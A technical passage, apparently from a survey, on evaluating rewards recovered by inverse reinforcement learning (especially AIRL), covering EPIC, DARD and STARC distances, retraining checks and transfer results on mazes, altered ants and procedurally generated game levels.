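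EPIC's guarantee has the same condition. Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent optimal for one reward loses at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ) under the other reward R. D is the EPIC distance between the two rewards, ‖R‖ measures the size of R, and K is the largest ratio of a transition's frequency under either optimal policy to its frequency in the sample. If the sample omits a transition that an optimal policy makes, no finite K exists and the theorem gives no bound. Even when K is finite, the bound can be loose. In the two-state world with all eight transitions sampled, it is at least 180D, although no policy can lose more than 1.

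Sampling only from good behaviour can hide errors as well. To test this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward for the maze that was correct except for a false peak on the far side of the wall. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's transitions and 0.017 on those of an agent moving at random. When they alternated between expert and random behaviour within each episode, the agent got round the wall and then strayed, and the distance rose to 0.397. They recommend sampling widely among plausible transitions.

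### Distances that use the dynamics

Step 1 of EPIC needs the reward of transitions that may be impossible, such as a household robot jumping across a room. A learned reward can have any value for impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces DARD, a distance that draws the next states from a model of the environment but otherwise works much like EPIC.

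In a simulated robot-arm task, Wulfe and colleagues compared a reward fitted directly to labels with one learned from preferences. The policy trained on the directly fitted reward returned 82.3, and the one trained on the preference-based reward returned 32.8. EPIC wrongly ranked the preference-based reward as closer to the true reward, with a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the directly fitted one. DARD ranked them correctly, with 0.064 for the preference-based reward and 0.050 for the other, but the small gap gives little idea of how much worse the preference-based policy was. Wulfe and colleagues warn that DARD is sensitive to noise when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward. DARD also assumes that the dynamics will stay similar, and they prove no bound on the loss.

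This problem with EPIC is less serious for AIRL's g. For a state-only reward, m(s) is g(s), so the canonical form is γg(s') minus a constant. EPIC then compares the two rewards only at the sampled next states, and g is as reliable as its training data for those states.

Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances called STARC, which provide a stronger guarantee. One version works as follows:

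1. Choose any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and compute its value V(s) under the reward.
2. For each state and action, average R(s, a, s') + γV(s') − V(s) over the next states that the action really leads to. This removes shaping, and also redistribution between next states, which EPIC and DARD leave in.
3. Divide the result by its overall size to remove scale, then measure the ordinary distance between the two rewards.

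A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically in the given environment. If we replace one policy with another that the recovered reward ranks at least as high, the true return can fall by at most a constant times the distance times the gap between the best and worst possible returns. Some such replacement always loses at least a smaller constant times the same quantity. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. EPIC's bound depends instead on the size of the reward, which shaping can make very large even if all policies have nearly the same return.

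The table illustrates the difference on the four-state ring by comparing the true reward, which is 1 in state 0, with the alternative that AIRL could equally well return. It uses uniform sampling and the version of STARC just described, with a random policy and a maximum distance of 2.

| Environment | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring with left and right only | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring with "stay" added | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1.18 |

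The two rewards are interchangeable on the original ring, and only DARD and STARC show this. EPIC shows that the rewards could lead to different behaviour under some other dynamics, but it doesn't identify those dynamics. Anyone computing DARD or STARC should use the dynamics of the environment where the new agent will act.

In random environments with 32 states, Skalse and colleagues found that STARC distances had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss of optimal policies, compared with 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. Distances estimated from samples are less precise. In a continuous robot-arm task, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 instead of 0, probably because the calculation turns all noise into positive distance. The estimates still ranked five rewards in the expected order, so they are useful for ranking candidates but not as absolute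 measures.

### Newer ways to compare rewards

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends these distances for offline evaluation when a dataset includes the true rewards. Such datasets are often small. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one square at a time can encounter fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show that the missing transitions distort the averages in EPIC and DARD. Their distance, SRRD, adds more averages to the canonical form to reduce this error. In their tests, it was better for telling whether two rewards recovered by inverse reinforcement learning came from the same agent. They reject STARC because values take a lot of compute to calculate, but this matters less to someone who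 will train a policy anyway.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead measures how similarly two rewards rank whole trajectories, because training policies in its environments takes too many resources. This comparison needs varied trajectories, and shaping can change the rankings if they start in different states. In the two-state world, a trajectory that starts in B, visits A once and then remains in B has a true return of 1.5, while one that starts in A and then remains in B has a true return of 1. Using f subtracts the soft value of the starting state from each return, which gives −1.448 and −0.948 and reverses the order. Ranking only trajectories that start in the same state is safer.

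EPIC, DARD and STARC ignore a reward's scale, but scale affects how a soft-optimal agent behaves. If the recovered reward in the two-state world is ten times too large, all three distances are zero, yet the new agent goes to B with probability 0.993 instead of 0.622. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lists several measures of reward error, from weak to strong. The weakest checks only the best action, and a stronger one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the noisy policies that the rewards produce. For soft-optimal policies in this example, the divergence is 1.23 in either state, which reveals the error.

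A wrong constant can also go unnoticed in tasks where episodes end. In the room example, the true reward was −1 per step and the recovered one was +1. If the sample includes the exit as a state with a reward of zero, the EPIC distance is 1. If it omits the exit, both rewards are constant, so their correlation is undefined.

Averages can hide errors among the highest rewards, which matter most because a new agent seeks them out. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which studies rewards for language models, therefore compares the whole distribution of standardised reward values. This can reveal differences among the highest rewards, but it should not be the only test, because a wrong reward can have the same distribution as the true one. In the two-state world, under uniform sampling, half the values are 0 and half are 1 for both the true reward and the reversed one.

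### Retraining from scratch

When the true reward is unknown, the first check is to freeze the recovered reward, train several new agents on it in the original environment, and compare them with the expert. Held-out demonstrations show whether the new agents choose actions with the same probabilities as the expert. A new free-form discriminator can also compare the agents' state-action pairs with the expert's.

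A pass shows that the reward can guide a beginner to the expert's behaviour, but not that it is the expert's reward, because the myopic reward log π also passes perfectly. Skalse and Abate point out that this may not matter for imitation, but it does matter for understanding the expert's motives.

When a new agent trained on the frozen reward fails, the cause may be the reward or the training. Comparing the new agent's discounted return under that reward, including the entropy bonus, with the old learner's can distinguish the two. If the new agent's return is lower, its training has not found the best policy. If its return is higher but it behaves less like the expert, the reward favours the wrong behaviour, perhaps because of a false peak or a wrong constant.

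Such failures are common enough that this check is always worth running. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) trained new agents on learned rewards for simple goals, such as moving at a certain velocity, but the agents did not learn the desired behaviour, even on exactly the same task. The learned reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one. Shaping alone could explain a low correlation, but it should not have changed what the new agents learned to do.

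*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. Classical methods fully optimise a policy for each candidate reward, so they test retraining in every round. GAIL and AIRL update the policy only slightly each time, so their final reward is never used to train a policy from scratch. Sapora and colleagues suggest occasionally resetting the policy to random weights while the reward is still changing. They also keep data from all past policies and average several discriminators. For AIRL, data from past policies bias f, so resets are the safer change to try first.

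### Retraining under changed dynamics

The next check is to change the environment in a way that could expose an error, then train again. On the four-state ring, for example, adding a "stay" action would distinguish the true reward from the alternative, but swapping left and right would not.

The best evidence is a short set of demonstrations from the expert in the changed environment. If the expert is not available, the user can train agents on several recovered rewards that fit the original demonstrations equally well. If these agents behave differently, the demonstrations and the method's assumptions do not determine what the expert would do in the changed environment.

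A pass rules out errors that this particular change would expose but gives little evidence about other changes, so it is better to try several. For example, Sapora and colleagues made simulated robots take a random action 5% of the time and, separately, varied the robots' limb lengths.

If a reward passes in the original environment but fails in one with new dynamics, it may contain shaping tied to the old dynamics, or a part that the demonstrations didn't determine. If the agent goes wrong mainly in states it couldn't reach before, missing data is a more likely cause than shaping.

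### Comparing random seeds

Running AIRL several times with different random seeds shows how much of g depends on chance. Each run adds its own arbitrary constant to g, so we should compute g on the same states for every run and subtract each run's mean. In the two-state world, one run might give −0.974 in A and 0.026 in B, and another −5 and −4. After we subtract the means, both runs give −0.5 and 0.5. We should not also divide by the standard deviation, because the entropy weight fixes the scale, so a difference in scale is a real error.

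If the runs disagree, the pattern of the differences can reveal the cause. Suppose one run on the ring returns the true reward and another returns the alternative. After subtracting the means, the two rewards differ by 0.75 in every state, with opposite signs in even and odd states. The rank test would confirm that this part of the reward is unidentified, so more demonstrations of the same kind would not help. If the runs differ only in rarely visited states, that suggests a lack of data.

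Agreement between seeds shows the result is stable, but every run could share the same mistake. For example, when the expert dislikes pressing "switch", every run with a state-only g returns the same value in both states. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards from different methods or datasets by their EPIC distance, because a larger group is more likely to be correct. This is better evidence than agreement between seeds, provided the methods do not share assumptions.

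AIRL's results can vary a lot between runs. In the maze experiment, Gleave and colleagues trained five AIRL rewards of each kind and kept the one with the highest true return. Someone who does not know the true reward cannot choose this way and should report the variation.

### States the expert avoided

The last check is to list the states where g is highest and how often the expert and the learner visited each one. A high value in a state with almost no visits needs an explanation, since it may be a false peak like the one in the maze. McKinney and colleagues call such errors "reward delusions" and note that they matter most when the false reward exceeds every reward in the states the data cover.

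A high value for a rarely visited state may still be correct. The expert may like the state but rarely go there because the journey is long or passes through a state it dislikes. Demonstrations that start in the rarely visited state can distinguish a correct value from a wrong one, since an expert that likes the state will tend to stay there if it can.

If all the high values are in well-visited states, the reward is less likely to mislead a new agent. The evidence is weaker when there are too many states to list, because a search can miss a narrow peak that a new agent later finds. The user can make the search more thorough by training an agent on g with a low entropy weight, starting it from many states, and inspecting where it settles.

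g should also be low in states the expert avoided because they are dangerous. If it is near the average there, a new agent could take a shortcut through them. When the expert consistently turns away from a state that would shorten its route, the demonstrations contain evidence that the state, or somewhere it leads, is bad. If no route of interest passes nearby, there is almost no such evidence, and the value of g is mostly extrapolation by the network.

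## How well recovered rewards have transferred in experiments

Retraining under changed dynamics is also the main way researchers have tested reward recovery methods. In most studies, they train an expert on a known reward, record its demonstrations, and recover a reward from those alone. They then train a new agent on the recovered reward in a changed environment and score it by the known reward. To see what score was possible, they train another agent on the known reward in the same changed environment.

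### AIRL's own tests

Fu and colleagues first tested transfer in their random 16-state worlds, which gave a reward of 1 for every step that began in one particular state. After AIRL had recovered a state-only g, they drew new transition probabilities and computed the best policy for g. It performed as well as the best policy for the true reward. The change was drastic because none of the old dynamics carried over, but the conditions were favourable. The true reward depended only on the state, and they used exact calculation instead of reinforcement learning.

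In the next test, an agent that moves like a sliding puck had to get round a wall in a small two-dimensional maze to reach a goal. The way round was on the left during the demonstrations and on the right for the new agents. Only the state-only AIRL reward led new agents to the goal consistently. Rewards that also depended on the action sent them along the old route, which the wall now blocked. A policy copied by GAIL scored −29.9, and the whole-trajectory method scored about −40 with either kind of reward.

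The best-known test uses the four-legged "ant". The expert ran forwards on four working legs, and the new agent had to run forwards after Fu and colleagues had shrunk and disabled its two front legs. The scores are averages over five runs.

| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| New policy, true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy, state-only AIRL reward | 130.3 |
| New policy, state-only reward from the whole-trajectory method | −43.4 |
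| New policy, state-action reward from the whole-trajectory method | −44.8 |
| GAIL's old policy, without retraining | −58.8 |

With the AIRL reward, the ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, a gait that none of the demonstrations showed. It did not move forwards with the other methods.

The gap between 130.3 and −58.8 overstates the reward's contribution because it includes the benefit of retraining. The AIRL agent trained on the new body, while GAIL's policy did not. The whole-trajectory method is also a poor comparison, since it had already done badly on the undamaged ant. The informative comparison is with an AIRL reward that depends on the action, which comes from the same method and also allows retraining. The ant trained on that reward failed to move forwards, which is good evidence that the state-only restriction matters.

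Restricting the reward to depend only on state can lower scores in plain imitation, where the environment doesn't change. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward, slightly above the expert's 1,811.2, but only 891.9 with a state-only one. On the normal ant the score fell from 1,238.6 to 1,089.3, and on two simpler tasks it hardly changed. Choosing a state-only reward so that it works in other environments therefore means losing some performance in the original one, and on some tasks a lot.

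### The ant in other laboratories

Several groups have rerun these tests while proposing their own methods. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Yip and Boots, 2018) repeated both the maze and ant tests. *oIRL* (2020), which proposes a version of AIRL with actions that last several steps, tried the AIRL reward on two other altered ants. The last column of the table divides the score with the AIRL reward by the score with the true reward. This ratio is only a rough guide, because a score of zero has no special meaning in these tasks.

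| Study | Altered ant | AIRL reward | True reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Two front legs disabled | 130.3 | 315.5 | 41% |
| Qureshi and colleagues | Two front legs disabled | 175.5 | 432.7 | 41% |
| *oIRL* | One leg shortened | 134.3 | 335.4 | 40% |
| *oIRL* | "Big Ant" | −11.6 | 142.9 | below zero |

The first three rows agree closely even though the groups used their own implementations, so AIRL's original result on the ant seems to be reproducible. The result is also modest, since the new agent gets well under half of the available score, and on the fourth ant the reward was useless.

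The maze result is less secure. Qureshi and colleagues got −8.07 with a state-only reward and −19.28 with a state-action one, compared with −4.98 when training on the true reward. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar −8.87 for the state-only version. However, Gleave and colleagues' new agents averaged −27.3 with a state-only reward, even in an unchanged maze. The method can evidently produce a good reward for this task, but not reliably.

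### Is the missing action cost to blame?

Qureshi and colleagues attribute the ant's shortfall to the state-only reward, which cannot express the penalty for large motor forces included in the true reward for walking and running tasks. In their experiments, the disabled ant moved too aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps. The missing penalty would also explain their imitation results, in which the state-only restriction lowered scores even more than in Fu and colleagues' tests. The score fell from 1,826 to 121 on HalfCheetah and from 646 to 271 on the normal ant.

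Letting the reward depend on the action does not fix this by itself, because the split between g and h is then arbitrary. Their state-action AIRL reward scored 46.1 on the disabled ant. Instead of letting the discriminator learn h, they therefore used empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions in a state can influence the next state. Empowerment is high where different actions reliably lead to different states, and zero where every action has the same effect. A separate network estimates it from the learner's own transitions. With empowerment as the potential in the shaping term and a state-action reward, the disabled ant scored 348.4, or 81% of the score with the true reward.

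This is a large improvement, but there is no general reason to expect it. g equals the true reward only if the potential equals the expert's soft value up to a constant, and empowerment is unrelated to what the expert values. In each state of the two-state world, the two actions lead with certainty to different states, so empowerment is the same in A and B. The shaping term is then a constant, and g is the myopic reward plus a constant, which does no better than a copied policy after we swap the controls. The method's success on the ant must depend on something particular to the ant, or on the other changes Qureshi and colleagues made to the training.

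*Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also casts doubt on the explanation. Its method gives the entropy term a weight that varies by state. Its rerun of state-only AIRL scored 111.7 on the disabled ant, and its weighted version, still with a state-only reward, scored 298.1. If the missing action cost were the main problem, no state-only reward should have done so well. The missing action cost probably explains some of the loss in imitation, where matching the expert's exact movements matters, better than it explains the loss in transfer.

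### Which learning algorithm to use

Zhang and colleagues instead blame the reinforcement learning algorithm for the poor transfer found in three earlier papers. They say that all three used SAC to run AIRL, which made AIRL look worse than it is. They tested all four combinations of SAC and PPO for recovering the reward and training the new agent.

They tested all four on five transfers. Three were between mazes, including one with several walls, and the other two were from the normal ant to the disabled ant and to an ant with legs twice as long. The baselines were a cloned policy and OPIRL, a 2022 method that recovers a reward from reused data by matching the expert's distribution of behaviour. They ran each method with five random seeds.

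Recovering the reward with PPO and training the new agent with SAC gave the best results on all five transfers, close to those of SAC trained on the true reward. Using PPO for both stages also did well on the simplest maze, where the wall had moved from one side to the other. Both combinations that recovered the reward with SAC did badly on all five transfers. Zhang and colleagues report only learning curves, so there are no scores to compare with the 41% above. If their curves for the disabled ant are typical, though, a plain state-only AIRL reward can do much better than that figure suggests.

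They also checked whether the result depended on when training stopped. They saved the reward at six points during the last million steps of training, in one maze and on the ant, and all six rewards transferred well. This is reassuring because an unconverged f contains errors that change with the learner.

The experiment supports the advice to recover rewards with PPO, but the reason for the advice is unclear. The two papers report the same five transfers but explain them differently. The earlier one identifies SAC's entropy bonus as the problem. For an expert who maximises reward alone, it derives an extra term in the recovered reward, equal to a multiple of the expected log-probability of the expert's next action. But in the finite worlds the theorem covers, such an expert takes its best action with probability 1 unless there is a tie, so the log-probability is zero and the extra term disappears.

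A better version of the argument is that SAC counts entropy twice, because AIRL's learner already receives an entropy bonus and SAC adds its own. In the two-state world, if SAC adds a second bonus with a weight of 1, training settles with the learner moving to B with probability 0.574 instead of 0.622, and g(B) − g(A) is 1.2 instead of 1. A new agent trained on that reward would still move to B with probability 0.646, which is close to the correct 0.622. Double counting alone therefore seems unlikely to ruin a transfer.

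In a later paper, Zhang and colleagues blame the variance from correcting for old data, but that argument does not apply to standard SAC. Old data could still do harm through the discriminator. In the earlier two-state calculation, old data raised the gap in g to about 1.8, a much larger error than double counting produces. If the discriminator in the SAC runs used old data, that is therefore a more likely cause than double counting.

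SAC may well train a better ant than PPO does, but a weak algorithm does not by itself explain why Fu and colleagues' agent scored less than half as much with the recovered reward as with the true one. They used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for both rewards, so a weak algorithm would have held back both agents. It could explain the gap only if the recovered reward were also harder to optimise.

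### Rewards that train a policy from scratch

A transfer test can fail because the dynamics changed, or because the reward could not have trained a new agent in any environment. *f-IRL* reports a test that separates these causes by training new agents in the unchanged environment on rewards recovered from a single expert trajectory. The table gives the new agent's return as a fraction of the expert's.

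| Source of the reward | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | not tested | not tested | −0.03 | not tested |
| Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| *f-IRL* | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |

*f-IRL* did not run AIRL on three of the tests because AIRL had already failed at imitation there, reaching at most 1% of the expert's return even with 16 trajectories. The paper ran AIRL with SAC and a state-only discriminator. Zhang and colleagues found that AIRL with SAC imitates almost perfectly on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, so SAC alone can't explain the failure. Their version had far more demonstration data and updated the policy several times per discriminator update. AIRL seems to be very sensitive to such choices, so a poor score for it in someone else's paper is weak evidence about the method.

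The *f-IRL* method avoids the problem of a discriminator that goes flat by keeping the reward in a separate network. In each round, it trains the policy on the current reward r with an entropy bonus. It then trains a free-form discriminator on states alone, which estimates the ratio of the expert's visit frequency ρ_E(s) to the learner's ρ(s). Finally, it changes the reward's parameters to reduce the difference between the two distributions, using the gradient

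(1/αT) × cov( Σ h(ρ_E(s)/ρ(s)), Σ ∇r(s) ).

The covariance is over the learner's trajectories, each sum runs over the T states in a trajectory, and α is the entropy weight. The function h is decreasing, and its form depends on the chosen measure of difference between the distributions. Descending this gradient raises the reward of states on trajectories where the expert's frequencies exceed the learner's.

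Once the learner matches the expert, every ratio is 1. The first sum is then the same for all trajectories, so the covariance is zero and the reward stops changing. The discriminator then contains no information, just as in GAIL, but the reward network keeps what it has learned. The method needs no h network, because the reward takes only the state as input. It still makes the same assumptions as AIRL about the environment, and it still assumes that the true reward depends only on the state.

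On the disabled ant, the *f-IRL* reward scored 141.1 and the one from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning scored 145.5. The *f-IRL* paper compares these with Fu and colleagues' figures of 130.3 for AIRL and 315.5 for the true reward. (It also gives −29.9 for GAIL, but that is GAIL's score in the maze. Its score on the ant was −58.8.) Agents trained with the first two rewards reached about 80% of the expert's return on the normal ant, but only about 45% of the true reward's score on the disabled one. The comparison is imperfect because the 315.5 comes from a different learning algorithm, but it suggests that a reward can pass the retraining test in the original environment and still lose much of its usefulness when the agent's body changes.

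The older maximum entropy method did about as well as *f-IRL* in both tests. Both methods keep a single reward function and repeatedly train a policy on it, and this seems more likely to make their rewards reusable than *f-IRL*'s new way of measuring the difference between distributions.

According to Zhang and colleagues, BC-IRL, a 2023 method, adjusts the reward so that the policy trained on it matches the demonstrations better. The method therefore directly optimises the reward's ability to train a policy, which the user would otherwise check afterwards. This should help with retraining in the original environment, but it does not help remove shaping from the reward, because every shaped version of a reward trains the same policy there.

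*f-IRL* also tested a cautious way to reuse a reward. An agent had to reach a hard-to-find goal in a square room where smaller rewards distracted it. A reward r̂, learned beforehand for visiting the whole room evenly, was highest far from the starting corner. The experiment added λ(γr̂(s') − r̂(s)) to the task reward instead of training the agent on r̂ directly. SAC did badly without this term and reached the goal under many more settings with it. Since it is a shaping term, errors in r̂ can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best. This makes the method attractive for someone who already has a reward for the new task and wants to use demonstrations only to speed up exploration.

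### New levels of a game

Some games generate a new level at random for every episode, so the new agent faces a different layout each time, whereas the environment changed once in *f-IRL*'s and AIRL's tests. Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2020), in *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, tested whether a reward learned on a few levels of such games would work on all of them.

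AIRL fails when applied directly to such a game with too few demonstrations, because the discriminator can recognize the expert's levels instead of the expert's behavior. Suppose a level can have one to ten objects and one to six enemies, which makes 60 combinations, and the expert has demonstrated three of them. The learner plays on random levels, so the discriminator can usually identify the expert's data just by counting objects and enemies. With 40 demonstrations, the discriminator's loss quickly fell to almost zero and the resulting reward was poor. Even 100 demonstrations were too few, but 1,000 were enough on three of the four tasks.

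Sestini and colleagues' solution was to make the learner play the same few levels that the expert had demonstrated. The layouts no longer distinguish the two, so the discriminator has to use their behaviour. After recovering a state-only reward in this way, they trained a new PPO agent on it in the full game. They also made several changes to AIRL:

- They updated the policy three to five times for each update of the discriminator, and kept older transitions in the learner's data.
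- They standardised the reward, so that its scale did not drift during training.
- They gave every episode the same length, which makes the reward's additive constant harmless.
- They saved the reward from an earlier point in training, because the final one might be overfitted.

The tasks were to reach a goal through a series of rooms, collect red potions while avoiding other items, find the way through a maze, and defeat an enemy using only ranged attacks. The table gives the average true reward per episode in the full game. The AIRL agents used a reward learned from 40 levels for the rooms task and from 20 levels for the others.

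| Task | New agent, AIRL reward | GAIL policy, same number of levels | GAIL policy, 100 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 12.19 | 9.00 | 9.21 |
| Potions | 3.78 | 1.71 | 2.38 |
| Maze | 141.87 | 33.77 | 66.00 |
| Ranged attack | 2.30 | 1.01 | 1.11 |

The new agents came close to the expert on all four tasks. This is among the most encouraging results for AIRL, since a reward learned from a few dozen demonstrations was good enough for levels that neither the expert nor the original learner had seen. However, the reward transferred only when training included enough levels. With 30 levels of the rooms task, the learner did well on those levels, but the reward did not work in the full game. Sestini and colleagues don't know of a way to tell in advance how many levels are enough.

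As with the ant, the comparison with GAIL gives AIRL an advantage, because the new agent practised on an unlimited supply of levels while GAIL's policy had seen at most 100. Sestini and colleagues argue that separating reward from shaping was essential, because removing h from the discriminator made the results worse on every task. But they report those results on the demonstrated levels, where they measure how well the learner imitates. They don't show whether a reward recovered without h would have trained a worse agent in the full game.

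The experiment also tests a different kind of change from a disabled leg. A new level changes the layout, but moving left still moves the agent left, and a red potion is still worth 1. Here g must give sensible values to unfamiliar arrangements of familiar things, which depends mostly on how well the network generalises. A reward could do this and still contain shaping that would do harm if the controls changed.

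### Several agents, and rewards that nobody reused

Some studies recover a reward without training a new agent on it. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended AIRL to several agents with separate rewards and discriminators. In one of their simulated tasks, three agents must cover three landmarks between them. In another, one agent tries to reach a target while an opponent tries to work out which target it is and block the way. They used 200 expert episodes of 50 steps each.

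They judged the recovered rewards by their correlation with the true rewards. In the competitive task, the average linear correlation was 0.69 for their method and 0.45 for a multi-agent version of GAIL. The rank correlation for their method differed between agents: it was 0.91 for the opponent but only 0.53 for the agent trying to reach the target.

They also tracked the correlation during training on the task with three landmarks. For GAIL it started high and then fell sharply, while for their method it stayed high throughout. This is direct evidence of the fading that theory predicts for a free-form discriminator. It also means that training for as long as possible, as is usual, is the wrong way to recover a reward from GAIL.

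Yu and colleagues used the recovered rewards only to train the original learners. Correlation doesn't show whether a new agent could learn from them, and that question remains open. Transfer would also be harder to define with several agents than with one, because each agent's environment includes the others. Replacing an opponent therefore changes the dynamics even if the physics stays the same. A good test would be to train a new agent on the recovered reward against opponents that the expert never faced.

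### What these tasks leave untested

The experts in all these experiments are trained agents. Their mistakes come from imperfect optimisation of a known reward rather than from systematic misconceptions about the world. A person might consistently overestimate a risk or follow a habit, and success with simulated experts provides little evidence of how much this would damage the recovered reward.

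Many papers test on the same maze and the same ant. This makes results easier to compare, but each new method has had years of earlier results on those tasks to improve on, and its advantages may not extend to other tasks. Even between the two altered ants in *oIRL*, AIRL's results differed widely, from 40% of the possible score on one to below zero on the other. Villin and colleagues tested on a much broader sample of 1,000 unseen environments, but each had only 20 states.

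These tasks also barely test whether the sizes of the recovered rewards are right. In the maze, almost any g that is highest at the goal and rises towards it will lead a new agent there. On the ant, g mainly has to increase with forward speed. A reward could be badly distorted in other ways and still pass. A harder test would involve a trade-off, such as a delivery robot balancing speed against the risk of spilling its load. If the new dynamics made speed riskier, the robot would choose correctly only when g had roughly the right size of speed reward relative to the spill penalty.

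When the expert is a person, there is no true reward to score against, so a study would need further demonstrations from the changed environment. Collecting these takes more work than shrinking a simulated ant's legs, but it would test the situation that most users of these methods are in.
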